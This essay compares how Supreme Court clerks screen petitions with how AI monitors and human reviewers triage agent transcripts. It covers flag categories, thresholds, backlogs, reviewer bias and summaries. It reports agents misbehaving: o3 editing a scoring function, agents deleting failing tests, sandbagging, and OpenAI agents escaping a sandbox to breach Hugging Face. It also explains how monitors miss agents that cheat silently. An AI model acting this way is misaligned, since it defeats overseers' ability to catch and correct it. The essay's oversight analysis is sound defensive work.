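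One line in the table has no basis in Rule 10. The justices discussed 45% of petitions from liberal lower-court rulings and only 14% of those from conservative ones, in a term when moderates and conservatives often controlled the Court. Grant, Hendrickson and Lynch found in *The Ideological Divide* that, even among cases with a conflict, the political leaning of the lower court's opinion affected whether the Court granted review. The written criteria therefore do not fully describe what gets through, so anyone judging a pipeline should compare what it escalates with the criteria it is supposed to apply.

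It is an open question whether AI monitors depend on cues in this way, but a company can test its own. It can remove the obvious signals from transcripts of known misconduct, such as a line in which the agent admits to cheating, and leave every action in place. If the monitor then catches far fewer cases, it has been relying on those signals and will usually miss an agent that cheats without commenting on it.

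### An AI monitor with three categories

A clerk can mention anything odd in the pool memo, but an AI monitor may be able to report only what fits the categories on its form. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a system in which this caused serious problems. Their company, Lumivate, runs an AI agent that takes food and drink orders by chat for a coffee brand in Singapore. A built-in AI "judge" served as the monitor. It read each test conversation and gave it a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization. It could also write a short note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate then decided whether the conversation passed overall.

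People read the same conversations in full. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. With so few problems, the system's true catch rate could be from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate had failed none of the conversations. Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with the two catches in the smaller batch. However, the larger batch appears to include those same conversations, so the catches more likely came from the monitor's scores, which the system logged separately.

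Part of the trouble came from the form, which had no category for 15 of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers confirmed across all the batches. Eight of those 15 involved losing track of the conversation, for example by adding an item to the cart that the customer never ordered. The others included orders that went through without a clear confirmation and poor handling of allergies.

Logs from a separate set of 220 conversations show that the monitor wrote a bug note on 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described a defect in the cart or in order confirmation, but the monitor filed 113 of those under "brand voice." An engineer looking for failed orders would have little reason to search complaints about tone.

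The gate did not use the scores or the notes, so better filing alone would not have helped. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. All 220 conversations passed. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

A defect can therefore get lost in three different ways, and each has its own check and repair.

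| What goes wrong | How to find out | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor does not notice the defect | People read some transcripts in full and compare | A better monitor, or more context for it |
| The monitor notices but picks the wrong category | Someone reads its notes beside the categories it chose | New categories |
| The right category leads nowhere | Someone follows a test item from each category to the reviewers' queue | A connection from the category to the queue |

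Zhang and colleagues conclude that their monitor detected most of the defects, but that the filing and the gate lost its findings. The evidence about the gate is strong because it comes directly from the logs. The evidence that the monitor detected real defects is weaker, because the 23 missed defects and the 114 notes come from different sets of conversations, and the researchers did not measure how many of the notes were correct. When two people independently labeled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The monitor had written notes on 57%. If the conversations were similar, most of the notes were false alarms, and connecting them to the gate would have failed more than half of all conversations. A company that repairs this kind of connection should therefore expect many false alarms.

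These percentages come from one company's system and will not hold elsewhere. A program generated the conversations, with extra weight on difficult situations, and a single analyst judged the batch with 23 defects. But a setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms also stopped flags from reaching anyone, so the broken connection is not unique to a small ordering service. In both cases, the company could not tell from a count of zero how many problems there were, and no statistical correction can recover the true number from that count.

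### Misconduct that no single item shows

Many of the ordering agent's defects also could not be seen in any single message. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's reply may be polite, and it is a mistake only because of the allergy and the dairy already in the cart. The researchers judged that the monitor did best on defects that one message reveals, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, and worst on those that depend on the whole conversation. These are rough grades rather than measured rates, and the monitor wrote many notes about carts and confirmations, which suggests that it caught at least some of the harder defects.

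A conflict between courts has the same property on a larger scale, because nobody can find one by reading a single decision. Petitioners who want a hearing help the Supreme Court by looking for conflicting rulings. They can still miss a conflict, since a court of appeals can obscure it by explaining at length why its case differs from earlier ones, as Watson points out. No one searches for related transcripts for an AI company unless the company assigns the job.

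Suppose coding agents sometimes delete a test and call it outdated. Tests do go out of date, so a reviewer who reads one such transcript, or even ten, would probably let the deletions pass. Now suppose a count shows that agents delete a test in 2% of sessions where all the tests pass and in 15% of sessions where one keeps failing. Some of those deletions may still be legitimate, but the difference is hard to explain unless agents are getting rid of tests they cannot satisfy. No single transcript contains this evidence, so even a perfect monitor that reads transcripts one at a time would miss it.

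People who misuse AI can spread their work out in the same way, across many requests or accounts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that hacking campaigns and work toward biological weapons often consist of requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic also reported attacks through stolen customer accounts, several of which it caught only by comparing many requests over time. Such comparisons require stored records, and the company is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers had chosen to have nothing stored, so better detection means less privacy for them.

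In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) compared monitors that look within one run of an agent with monitors that look across runs. They built 120 sets of artificial accounting documents, planted one error in each of 100 sets, and had an AI auditing system process them in 220 runs. The system was unfinished, so it treated every document as an invoice, and its document-comparison step received nothing to compare. The within-run monitors checked the documents in a single run, often by comparing them with one another. A cross-run monitor flagged a whole run if it was unusually far from the average of all the others.

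The researchers' scheme rated all 10,136 findings from the within-run monitors as marginal. It rated 23 of the 97 findings from the cross-run monitors as critical. Boston and colleagues conclude that a team treating all findings alike would bury those 23 under more than 10,000 routine ones. That is probably right, but the study does not show that cross-run monitors find more serious problems, because the researchers had assigned each monitor a suggested severity in advance and the final ratings match those settings exactly. In addition, one monitor produced 74 of the 97 cross-run findings, and the researchers' list of monitors describes it as within-run.

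None of the monitors detected the planted errors either. Runs with an error looked the same as runs without one, because the system's own faults hid the planted errors' effects. Another monitor checked whether the system had processed every required document. It raised a critical finding in all 220 runs, but only because the test software had counted hidden files as documents. Of the 243 findings that the rules sent to people, 220 came from this counting error.

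The marginal findings are more useful for anyone writing criteria. Nearly all of them, 10,057, came from one monitor that fired about 46 times in every run because the system was reading every document as an invoice. That fault helped make the system useless for its purpose, finding errors. Yet the rules rated each finding separately as marginal and sent all of them to automated tracking without human review. The researchers understood the fault because they looked at the whole pattern. A reviewer who relied on the rules would have seen the miscounted files but not the finding that best explained why the system didn't work.

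### A procedure for writing criteria

1. **Describe actions, and assign the exclusions.** Each category should refer to what an agent did, with an example that belongs in it and a similar one that does not. If the criteria leave something out on purpose, such as ordinary mistakes, they should name the person or team that handles it instead.

2. **Add a category for "unusual, fits nothing."** The monitor should use it when something seems wrong but no other category applies, and should write a sentence explaining why. "Brand voice" had become a category of this kind by accident, without anyone reading it as one. A person needs to go through the unusual items regularly and create a proper category when several of them resemble each other. Many will be false alarms, so this works only if the monitor's instructions ask for things that are odd and potentially harmful, not just odd.

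3. **Check that every category leads to a reviewer.** Someone places a clearly labeled test item in each category, including the unusual one, and confirms that it appears in a person's queue. The check takes little time because it tests only the connections and not the monitor's judgment. It needs repeating whenever engineers change a category, a threshold or a setting, and it should cover every platform separately. Free-text notes need a destination as well. If a monitor can write down a suspicion that no later stage reads, the company has paid for the observation and thrown it away.

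4. **Review patterns across items separately.** A different tool or person should group stored transcripts by agent, account, task and type of action, and look for rates that differ without a good reason. This review has to include items that the monitors rated minor or did not flag, because the pattern may consist entirely of them. When it finds something, it should escalate the pattern as one item, with the counts and a few full transcripts attached. Otherwise reviewers will get the transcripts one at a time and may dismiss each of them, quite reasonably, as harmless.

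## Setting the threshold and dividing the reviewers' time

A company with good criteria still has to decide how suspicious a transcript must look before its monitor flags it, and which flags its reviewers should read. Suppose agents produce a million transcripts in a week, 100 of which are bad, and the monitor reads all million. If it flags 95% of the bad transcripts (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate), it will flag 95 bad transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones.

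If the reviewers have time for 50 flags a week and pick them at random, they will find one bad transcript every two weeks on average, and in about six weeks out of ten they will find none. Hiring a few more people would hardly help, because at half an hour per flag, the whole queue would take about 5,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 126 people.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The company can raise the monitor's threshold, add a second-stage filter, or keep every flag and read the highest-scoring ones. How much each option helps depends on how well the scores separate bad transcripts from harmless ones. The table below assumes that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. It also assumes that the second-stage filter cuts false positives 185-fold, as Anthropic reported for its own filter, and that it keeps half of the true positives.

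| Method | Bad transcripts in the queue | Harmless ones in the queue | Bad ones among the 50 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, random picks | 95 | 9,999 | 0.5 |
| Stricter threshold (0.01% false alarms), random picks | 60 | 100 | 19 |
| Second-stage filter, random picks | 48 | 54 | 23 |
| Original threshold, 50 highest scores | 95 | 9,999 | 39 |

Ranking does best here, but it would do less well in practice, because many harmless transcripts look extremely suspicious and the bell curves imply that almost none do. In Anthropic's later review of its contractors' chats, nearly all the transcripts marked as high risk came from the company's own teams or from people hired to attack the safeguards. The top of a ranked list could easily consist of such tests, so the company would need to label known tests before ranking.

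A ranked list also favors blatant misconduct. If transcripts of agents copying passwords always get middling scores, reviewers who read only the top 50 will never see one, however many there are. The score needed to reach the top 50 also depends on volume. A transcript that ranks fortieth in a quiet week may rank four-hundredth in a busy one, even though nobody has decided that it matters less. But ranking keeps the other flags on record, so a reviewer can go further down the list later. With the stricter threshold, 35 bad transcripts lose their flags, and reviewers can't tell them apart from the rest of the million.

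A second-stage filter can consider more context than a single score reflects, but it may share the monitor's weaknesses or add its own. METR used AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts from a 2026 security incident at OpenAI, which cost roughly $400,000. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports METR's warning that the model reading the transcripts would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" under review. A filter that did this would tend to discard the transcripts in which an agent justifies its misconduct well.

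### Error rates in a recent test

The 95% and 1% in the opening example are probably generous. Hall and Thompson tested five models as auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labeled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

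These are good results for a set of test transcripts, but in live traffic a 5% false-alarm rate would take up a great deal of reviewers' time. A million transcripts would produce about 50,000 false alarms. If the 100 bad transcripts were all cases of sandbagging, the auditors would flag 80 of them, and reviewers reading 50 random flags a week would need about three months to come across one. A company could set a stricter threshold than 5%, but the auditors would then miss more of the bad transcripts.

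The test transcripts may also have been easier than real ones. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model was asked to write a program for a coding contest but instead edited the scoring function so that every answer passed. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept anything, and every auditor recognized the cheating. Researchers produced most of the sandbagging cases by telling models to underperform, then editing the instruction out of the models' reasoning. Nobody knows how closely these transcripts resemble those of an agent that underperforms without being told to.

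Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have solved this, but they used METR's wording to keep their results comparable. A company that upgrades its monitor should make sure its software does not record a refusal as "no flag," because that would reduce coverage while every transcript still appeared to have been read.

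Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is. The estimate is reliable only if the behavior is fairly common. If 10% of transcripts are bad, an auditor with 80% recall and 5% false alarms flags 12.5% of them, and simple algebra recovers the 10%. If 0.01% are bad, it flags 5.0075%, and nearly all of those are false alarms. Underestimating the false-alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point would make the bad behavior look about 13 times more common than it is.

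### Clerks who recommended too few grants

Supreme Court clerks also set an unwritten threshold. David Stras, a former clerk who was then a law professor at the University of Minnesota, went through about 20,000 pool memos in Justice Blackmun's papers from the 1984, 1985, 1991 and 1992 Terms. ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In* gives his counts of grant recommendations alongside the number of opinions the Court issued.

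| Term | Grants recommended by the pool | Opinions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 107 | 151 | 71% |
| 1985 | 111 | 159 | 70% |
| 1991 | 86 | 116 | 74% |
| 1992 | 83 | 114 | 73% |

The number of opinions only roughly matches the number of grants, but the ratios agree with what Stras said in SCOTUSblog's *"Ask the Author" with David Stras*, that the pool recommended about 70% as many grants as the Court made every year. The justices therefore took dozens of cases each term that the pool had advised them to refuse. In 35 of these cases from the first two terms, the lower courts were not even in conflict. Most were of little wider interest, but one, *Goldman v. Weinberger*, concerned whether the Air Force could forbid an officer to wear a yarmulke.

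Stras and other former clerks say the gap exists because clerks fear recommending a bad grant, which is more embarrassing than overlooking a good petition. The justices may find a defect in a case they have taken and dismiss it after months of work, wasting one of the few places on the docket. Former clerks say it is less embarrassing to have the justices take a case against their advice than to be known for recommending too many grants. Stephen Smith, who clerked for Justice Thomas in 1993, thought some colleagues took pride in never having recommended a grant.

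This explanation is plausible, but it is based on recollections, and the counts alone can't confirm it. The clerks may have applied Rule 10 more strictly than the justices did, and there is no outside standard for judging who was right. Clerks may also share the tendencies of the justices they work for. In a later study of petitions from the 1987 to 1993 Terms, only Justice Byron White's clerks recommended grants noticeably more often than other clerks, and Stras found that White voted to grant more often than any other justice.

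ABA Journal's *Cert Pool Clerks Getting Stingier While Docket Shrinks, Study Says* reports that recommendations to grant fell from 2.5% of petitions in the two earlier terms to 1.4% in the later ones, as the pool grew from six justices to eight. Stras suggests that a clerk writing for nearly the whole Court becomes more careful. But the number of petitions rose by about 45% over the same period, and the percentage would have fallen anyway if most of the additional ones were weak. The ratio of recommendations to grant to cases the Court decided stayed near 70%, so by that measure the clerks did not become stingier.

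The pool also cannot explain the whole decline in the Court's docket. ABA Journal's *After Five Justices Are Seated, Supreme Court Docket Falls "Off a Cliff"* describes a further study in which Stras looked at more than 2,500 petitions that had received at least one vote to grant. He attributed much of the decline to the arrival of five new justices between 1986 and 1993, and most of all to Ruth Bader Ginsburg replacing White.

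Stras also found that the pool and the Court disagreed on 1.46% of petitions in the earlier terms and 0.86% in the later ones. These rates are low mostly because both agreed to refuse so many petitions. They still disagreed on roughly 58 petitions a term in the earlier period and roughly 49 in the later one, which are large numbers for a Court that issued between 114 and 159 opinions. A monitor's accuracy can mislead in the same way. In the opening example, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of transcripts.

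### Petitions that arrive in summer

If fear of embarrassment makes clerks cautious, new clerks should be the most cautious. They arrive in July, get a few days of training from the clerks they replace, and start with the petitions that pile up over the summer. The justices consider these petitions at the "Long Conference" in late September. In five recent terms, they considered an average of 1,849 petitions there and granted 0.6%, compared with 1.1% at the other conferences.

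In *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, Blake, Hacker and Hopwood (2015) tested whether clerks were part of the reason. Most new clerks come from courts of appeals, which correct ordinary errors, and one former clerk remembered finding everything worth hearing at first, so there was reason to expect the opposite. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,000 paid petitions from Blackmun's papers for the 1987 to 1993 Terms and kept the 1,179 that came from 12 federal courts of appeals.

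A simple comparison of summer petitions with later ones could mislead if one group was stronger. Blake and colleagues therefore used nearest-neighbor matching, which compares each petition from the Long Conference with the most similar ones from other conferences, and vice versa. They judged similarity by shared cues, such as a conflict between courts. Any remaining difference in the clerks' recommendations is then more likely to come from the season.

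Clerks made positive recommendations on 7.7 of every 100 petitions overall, including recommendations for milder steps than a grant, such as asking the other side to respond. Among similar petitions, the Long Conference lowered the rate by 2.8 per 100, or 36%. The researchers estimated that without this caution, clerks would have made about five more positive recommendations in the sample. The justices followed such recommendations about 71% of the time, so by this estimate the Court would have granted nearly four more summer cases on top of 24, an increase of about 15.5%.

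Mann, a former clerk, commented on the study in *Academic highlight* and found its result consistent with how clerks behaved during his own term. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is uncertain. By the study's counts, clerks recommended denying 189 of the 204 summer petitions, so 7.4% received a positive recommendation, almost the same as the overall 7.7%. Nearly the entire effect therefore appears only after matching, which is odd because the researchers found no significant difference in the strength of petitions from month to month. The effect was statistically significant in their main model, which treated recommendations as positive or negative, but not in one that graded them by strength.

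The reported margin of error on the 15.5% is 6.9 points, but the formula in the footnote is the standard one for a poll and fits a simple percentage from 204 people. The 15.5% combines two separate estimates and depends on four hypothetical cases, so its real uncertainty must be larger. The matching also uses features taken from the clerks' own memos. If a nervous clerk plays down a conflict between courts, the matching will treat the petition as weak, and the result will miss some of the clerk's caution.

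The low grant rate at the Long Conference has other possible explanations. The law professors Margaret and Richard Cordray thought the sheer number of petitions numbs the justices. They also noted that the Court grants more cases later in the term, when it needs to fill its oral argument calendar. Both explanations concern the justices and wouldn't by themselves make clerks recommend fewer grants. But the clerks also have a large number of petitions to get through, and the study cannot separate the effect of being new from that of a heavy workload.

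Feedback from the justices may end new clerks' caution. The clerks hear nothing about their recommendations until the Long Conference, then hear regularly. A rise in grant recommendations concentrated in the first months fit the data significantly better than no change, but a steady rise over the year did not. Unlike the complaints an AI monitor usually gets, this feedback includes both kinds of error, because clerks also see the Court take cases they had advised it to refuse.

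### Monitors corrected only on their false alarms

A monitor has no reputation to protect, but its threshold will probably drift upward, much as a cautious clerk's does, if engineers improve it by working through reviewers' complaints. Reviewers never see the transcripts the monitor misses, so they complain only about false alarms, and every correction will make it flag less. This is an inference from how the Court selects cases. Neither Stras nor Blake and colleagues studied software, so their percentages are not a forecast for a monitor.

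An invented example shows how the drift could look like progress. The monitor starts with the 95 true flags and 9,999 false alarms from the opening example. Every two weeks, engineers add an exception for the most annoying kind of false alarm. Each exception removes 10% of the remaining false alarms and, by accident, 2% of the remaining true flags. After 20 exceptions, about 1,200 false alarms and 63 true flags remain. Precision has risen from 1% to 5% and reviewers are happier, but the monitor no longer flags a third of the bad transcripts it used to catch.

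Losing 32 transcripts to remove thousands of false alarms might be worthwhile, since the reviewers could read only 50 flags anyway. But nobody made this trade knowingly, and the team's records would show the removed false alarms but not the lost transcripts. Some of the complaints will also be wrong, as when Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags about training environments. A correction based on such a complaint would make the monitor ignore a real problem.

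This problem is fairly easy to fix. Before engineers adopt an exception, they can run the changed monitor on stored transcripts with known misconduct and count how many true flags disappear. Whoever approves the change can then compare that number with the number of false flags removed. Engineers have to add to the collection whenever someone discovers a miss by another route, such as an outside complaint or a crash, because these discoveries are the only corrections that arise naturally and push the monitor toward flagging more. The collection also needs enough examples of each kind of misconduct, since 30 transcripts are too few to detect a 2% loss.

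### Surges and backlogs

The number of flags is rarely constant. A new model may behave differently, engineers may connect a monitor to another platform, or one faulty tool may set off thousands of identical flags. Suppose a surge leaves 5,000 flags waiting for reviewers who can read 50 a week. If no new flags arrive, they need 100 weeks to clear the backlog. If new flags take up 40 of the 50 weekly reviews, only ten are left for the backlog, and clearing it takes 500 weeks.

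Even a small permanent excess of flags eventually has the same result. If 60 flags arrive each week and reviewers read 50 in order of arrival, more than 500 will be waiting after a year, and a new one will wait more than ten weeks. By then the agent may have repeated the behavior many times, or the company may have replaced the model. If reviewers read the newest flags first, they stay up to date but may never reach the older ones. At Anthropic the order would hardly matter, because clearing a single week's roughly 100,000 flags at 50 a week would take 38 years.

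Anyone judging a pipeline should therefore ask what happens to a flag that nobody reads. Many systems probably let it expire or leave it in storage, and the company may later report it among the flags that "did not lead to an incident." Closing it as unread, with the date and reason, is more honest. The company can then count unread flags by category and notice, for instance, that it has not opened one about copied passwords since March.

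Reviewers need a different method during a surge than in an ordinary week. If one faulty tool is responsible, a reviewer can read ten of the resulting flags, confirm the cause and close the rest as a group. Someone should still check a few that differ most from the others, since real misconduct during a surge would be easy to mistake for another false alarm. If the flags have many causes, a random sample of 50 gives a rough idea of what the 5,000 contain. Raising the threshold for a few weeks may also be unavoidable, but the change needs an end date. Temporary thresholds tend to become permanent, especially when the people who would otherwise object have less to read because of them.

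The Court's clerks had this kind of backlog. Until Chief Justice Rehnquist set a two-week deadline for pool memos, a clerk could put off a petition until the end of the summer. A deadline guarantees that somebody looks at each item, but it does not give reviewers more time. A clerk with too many petitions can meet it by reading each one faster, and a recommendation to deny is the easiest to write quickly.

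### From the flag to the shutdown

A short queue doesn't help if people act too slowly on what they find in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is detailed enough to distinguish several delays.

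The agents had been misusing Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, as a message board and then as a route to the internet. On June 26 they gained administrator access to it. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until their activity caused the service to fail late on July 4. The next day responders found the unauthorized administrator account and took the service offline.

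The flag came within about a day, and people investigated it promptly. The eight days between the alert and the shutdown came from a human judgment, and neither a better monitor nor more reviewers would have shortened them. Some information also failed to reach the leaders in charge of incident response. An internal team had seen agents using the message board in late May, and the responders saw it again in June, but by early July those leaders still did not know about it or understand what it meant.

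OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. On July 8 agents found another way onto the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. No alert led OpenAI to this intrusion while it was happening. The next important alert came on July 19, about unusual account activity inside OpenAI's systems, and the company didn't connect it to Hugging Face until July 20.

| Alert | What people did | Time from alert to shutdown |
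|---|---|---|
| June 27: agents scanning the internal network | Investigated, let the run continue | 8 days |
| July 5: Artifactory unavailable | Found the break-in, took the service offline | Less than a day |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC: unusual account activity | Investigated, began stopping the tests at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The timeline doesn't show when someone first looked at the July 19 alert, so those five and a half hours include both the wait for a reviewer and the investigation. That would be a quick response for most office work, but in the meantime agents read 956 stored secrets, took over an underlying server and created a new administrator account. One agent finished its original task three minutes before responders began to stop the tests.

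OpenAI has since set targets for separate parts of the delay. Its system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. In June the run continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. The pause rule reverses that default, so a responder no longer has to take a personal risk to halt an experiment. Having to take that kind of risk made clerks reluctant to recommend a grant.

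OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is believable, though the company made it after learning exactly what to look for. It also assumes that the responder would have stopped the run, and the June alert shows that an alert does not guarantee this.

A rule to pause when in doubt is practical only for a small class of alerts. The stricter threshold in the opening example produces 160 flags a week. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each takes 80 hours, the full working time of two people, and the rule would also interrupt 100 harmless sessions. With the original threshold, the same rule would interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions a week, and staff would soon find ways around it.

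### Dividing a week of fifty reviews

Urgent alerts should therefore have their own threshold and staff, so that they don't use up any of the 50 ordinary reviews. An alert is urgent if a delay would make the harm worse, as when an agent is currently using a stolen password. An alert about a test that an agent rewrote last week usually isn't urgent, even if the monitor gives it a very high score.

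For the ordinary reviews, the value of reading a flag depends on more than the monitor's suspicion score. A simple measure is the chance that the transcript is bad, multiplied by the harm a review could prevent and divided by the time it takes to read. Suppose one flag has a 60% chance of being a rewritten test, which counts as one unit of harm and takes ten minutes to check. Another has a 2% chance of being a sabotaged training run, which counts as 500 units and takes an hour. By this measure, the second scores nearly three times as high as the first, although a list sorted by suspicion score would put it far lower. The 500 is a guess, but the second flag still comes first as long as sabotage is more than 180 times as harmful as a rewritten test.

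The measure should account for repetition. The first few rewritten tests show the company that it has a problem, but the thirtieth adds very little, so limiting how many near-identical flags enter the queue gives reviewers time for others. A reasonable starting point might be 30 reviews for the flags with the highest value, ten for categories or platforms that would otherwise get none, and ten for flags chosen at random from the rest. No study supports these exact proportions, and a company should change them as it learns where its reviewers find problems.

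The ten random transcripts are the hardest to defend in a busy week, because with the numbers from the opening example they would turn up only three or four bad transcripts a year. But nobody would otherwise have read those few, because the monitor scored them too low. If two of four involve copied passwords, the company has learned that its monitor ranks that whole category too low. The company can't learn anything from the random ten about transcripts the monitor never flagged, so those require a separate audit.

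## Deciding what reviewers read and whether they see a recommendation

The company decides in advance whether a reviewer who opens one of the week's fifty flags sees the full transcript, an AI-written summary, or a summary that ends with a recommendation such as "false alarm, close." A recommendation saves time, but it makes the reviewer's decision harder to interpret. A reviewer who closes the flag as recommended may have judged the case and agreed, or may have just followed the advice, in which case the AI system effectively decided the outcome.

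### Agreement between clerks and justices

Political scientists have the same difficulty with pool memos. In the Court terms that Stras studied, the pool and the Court agreed on nearly all petitions. But most petitions are weak, so a clerk and a justice who never communicated would also have agreed on nearly all of them. Justice John Paul Stevens stayed out of the pool in those years, and his votes presumably matched its recommendations most of the time too.

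To measure a clerk's influence, a researcher has to estimate how the justice would have voted without the memo. Black and Boyd (2012) did this in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, using records from Justice Blackmun's papers on 305 cases from four terms. They controlled for each justice's initial inclination in a case by comparing votes that seemed about equally likely to favor a grant before any advice, then checked whether the advice still made a difference.

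Suppose that what researchers know about a justice and a petition suggests a 40% chance of a vote to grant. If justices in that position vote to grant 40% of the time whatever the clerk recommends, the advice has no effect, however often the two agree. If they vote to grant 55% of the time after a recommendation to grant and 30% after a recommendation to deny, the advice has probably changed some votes. The method depends on an accurate estimate of the justice's initial inclination. If the clerk and the justice both noticed a strength in the petition that the researchers did not measure, their agreement will look like the clerk's influence on the justice.

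Black and Boyd found that whether clerks could change votes depended on the quality of the petition, whether the clerk recommended a grant or a denial, and how close the clerk and the justice were ideologically. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court’s Agenda-Setting* (2014), Black, Boyd and Bryan studied petitions that made the discuss list in the 1986 to 1993 Terms. They found that justices were more likely to follow a recommendation when it fit the cues in the memo. Justices were also significantly more likely to follow a recommendation to grant if the clerk worked in an ideologically close chambers rather than a distant one.

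Justices seem to compare the advice with the description of the case, which is reassuring, but the same clerk writes both. If the clerk plays down a conflict between courts and then recommends a denial, the description will support the advice, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

The effect of ideological closeness is harder to explain by the merits, because a petition does not get stronger when a like-minded clerk reads it. This argument assumes that petitions go to clerks at random, which may not always have been true. Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, cite a 1996 memo in which Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that clerks were not honoring the random assignment. The Court assigned petitions randomly to keep politically charged ones from going regularly to chambers with a stake in them. If clerks also traded petitions a few years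 earlier, liberal clerks may have ended up with petitions that liberal justices already wanted to hear.

Even a small influence can matter under the rule of four, because a petition with three firm votes needs only one more. Black and Boyd suggest that a clerk's advice could determine whether the Court takes such a case. Studies of votes also leave out petitions that never make the discuss list, where clerks probably matter most.

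### Persuasion and delegation

Rehnquist had started the debate about clerks himself, as a young lawyer in 1957. He thought most clerks were more liberal than the justices and worried about "unconscious slanting" in their memos on petitions. He was much less worried about cases the Court had agreed to hear. He wrote that it was unreasonable to suppose an eminent judge would abandon his own views because someone just out of law school told him to.

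In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) tested whether clerks influence the justices' later votes on who wins. They measured clerks' politics by their disclosed political donations. More than 70% of the clerks had donated, compared with about 5% of the general public.

Justices tend to hire clerks who share their views, which is the main obstacle to measuring clerks' influence. Peppers and Zorn surveyed 532 former clerks and found that clerks' politics affected justices' votes even after accounting for the justices' own politics. But a justice who grows more conservative will probably hire more conservative clerks and cast more conservative votes. The clerks' politics and the justice's votes would then change together even if the clerks had no influence.

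Bonica and colleagues avoided this problem by using hiring dates. Justices usually choose clerks one or two terms before they start, so a clerk who began in July 2015 probably reflected the justice's views in 2014. If the justice's views then shifted unexpectedly, the shift could not have affected the choice of clerk. The researchers could therefore compare changes in a justice's clerks with changes in the justice's votes and treat the connection as the clerks' effect. This assumes that justices do not foresee their own changes of mind and hire for them, which seems reasonable.

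The effect was modest overall. An average justice would cast about 4% more conservative votes in a term with their most conservative clerks than in a term with their most liberal ones. The difference rose to 12% in closely divided cases, 17% in high-profile cases and 22% in legally significant ones.

Bonica and colleagues consider two ways clerks could have this effect. A justice may delegate the reading and not notice that the clerk's account is slanted, which should happen most in minor cases that bore the justice. Or a clerk may openly persuade the justice, which should work best in close cases that the clerk cares about. The results fit persuasion better, but the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

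They are weaker evidence against delegation, because donations show only a clerk's political leaning. If a justice left a dull pension dispute entirely to a clerk, the clerk's politics might favor neither side, and the votes would show no ideological effect even though the clerk had decided the case. Justices are also more likely to delegate decisions on petitions than decisions on the cases they accept, since they may read only a memo before refusing a case but receive full briefs and hear argument before deciding one.

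An AI company needs different remedies for the two problems. More time and easier access to the transcript would help a reviewer who relies on a summary because there is nothing else to read. These changes would help much less if the reviewer has read everything and is then given a confident, well-written argument. If the pattern at the Court carries over to AI review, which nobody has shown, such arguments would have the most effect on close and important incidents, which a company would especially want a person to decide independently.

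### What a pool memo includes and leaves out

A memo can influence a justice through its description of the case as well as its recommendation. Wallander studied both in pool memos from 1986 to 1993. The memos name lower-court judges and sometimes quote them. They also identify the parties, report any conflict the parties allege, and mention outside briefs and the position of the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court.

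Wallander found that the clerk's recommendation influenced the Court's decision. The Court was also significantly more likely to grant a petition when the clerk's memo contained certain information from lower-court judges, attorneys or the parties. Wallander takes this as a sign that justices use the information. But clerks may write fuller memos about petitions they already consider strong, since a clerk who plans to recommend a denial has little reason to quote a dissenting judge at length. In that case, the strength of the petition would explain both the quotation and the grant, and adding quotations to the memo on a weak petition would not make a grant more likely.

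Peppers and Zorn write that a clerk could mislead with a memo by misrepresenting the facts, making a disagreement between courts look smaller than it is, or giving an attractive policy reason for refusing the case. A justice who reads only the memo might notice a weak policy reason but has no way to notice a missing fact.

The same thing can happen in a summary of an AI agent's session, even if the summary makes no recommendation. Suppose reviewers read that the agent "removed an outdated test after it failed." Most would close the flag, because "outdated" implies that the removal was justified, which is what they were supposed to decide. The summary could also accurately describe the same event as "deleted a test 40 seconds after it failed, without opening the file," which would probably lead to a different decision.

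At the Court, each pool justice's own clerks can compare the memo with the petition. An AI summary needs a similar check against the original, and a second model that reads only the first model's summary can't provide it.

### An experiment with randomly assigned advice

Researchers can instruct an AI agent to make recommendations by coin flip, which nobody can ask Supreme Court clerks to do. A coin flip has nothing to do with the merits, so if reviewers tend to follow these recommendations, the cause is influence rather than shared good judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran an experiment of this kind for Anthropic in 2026.

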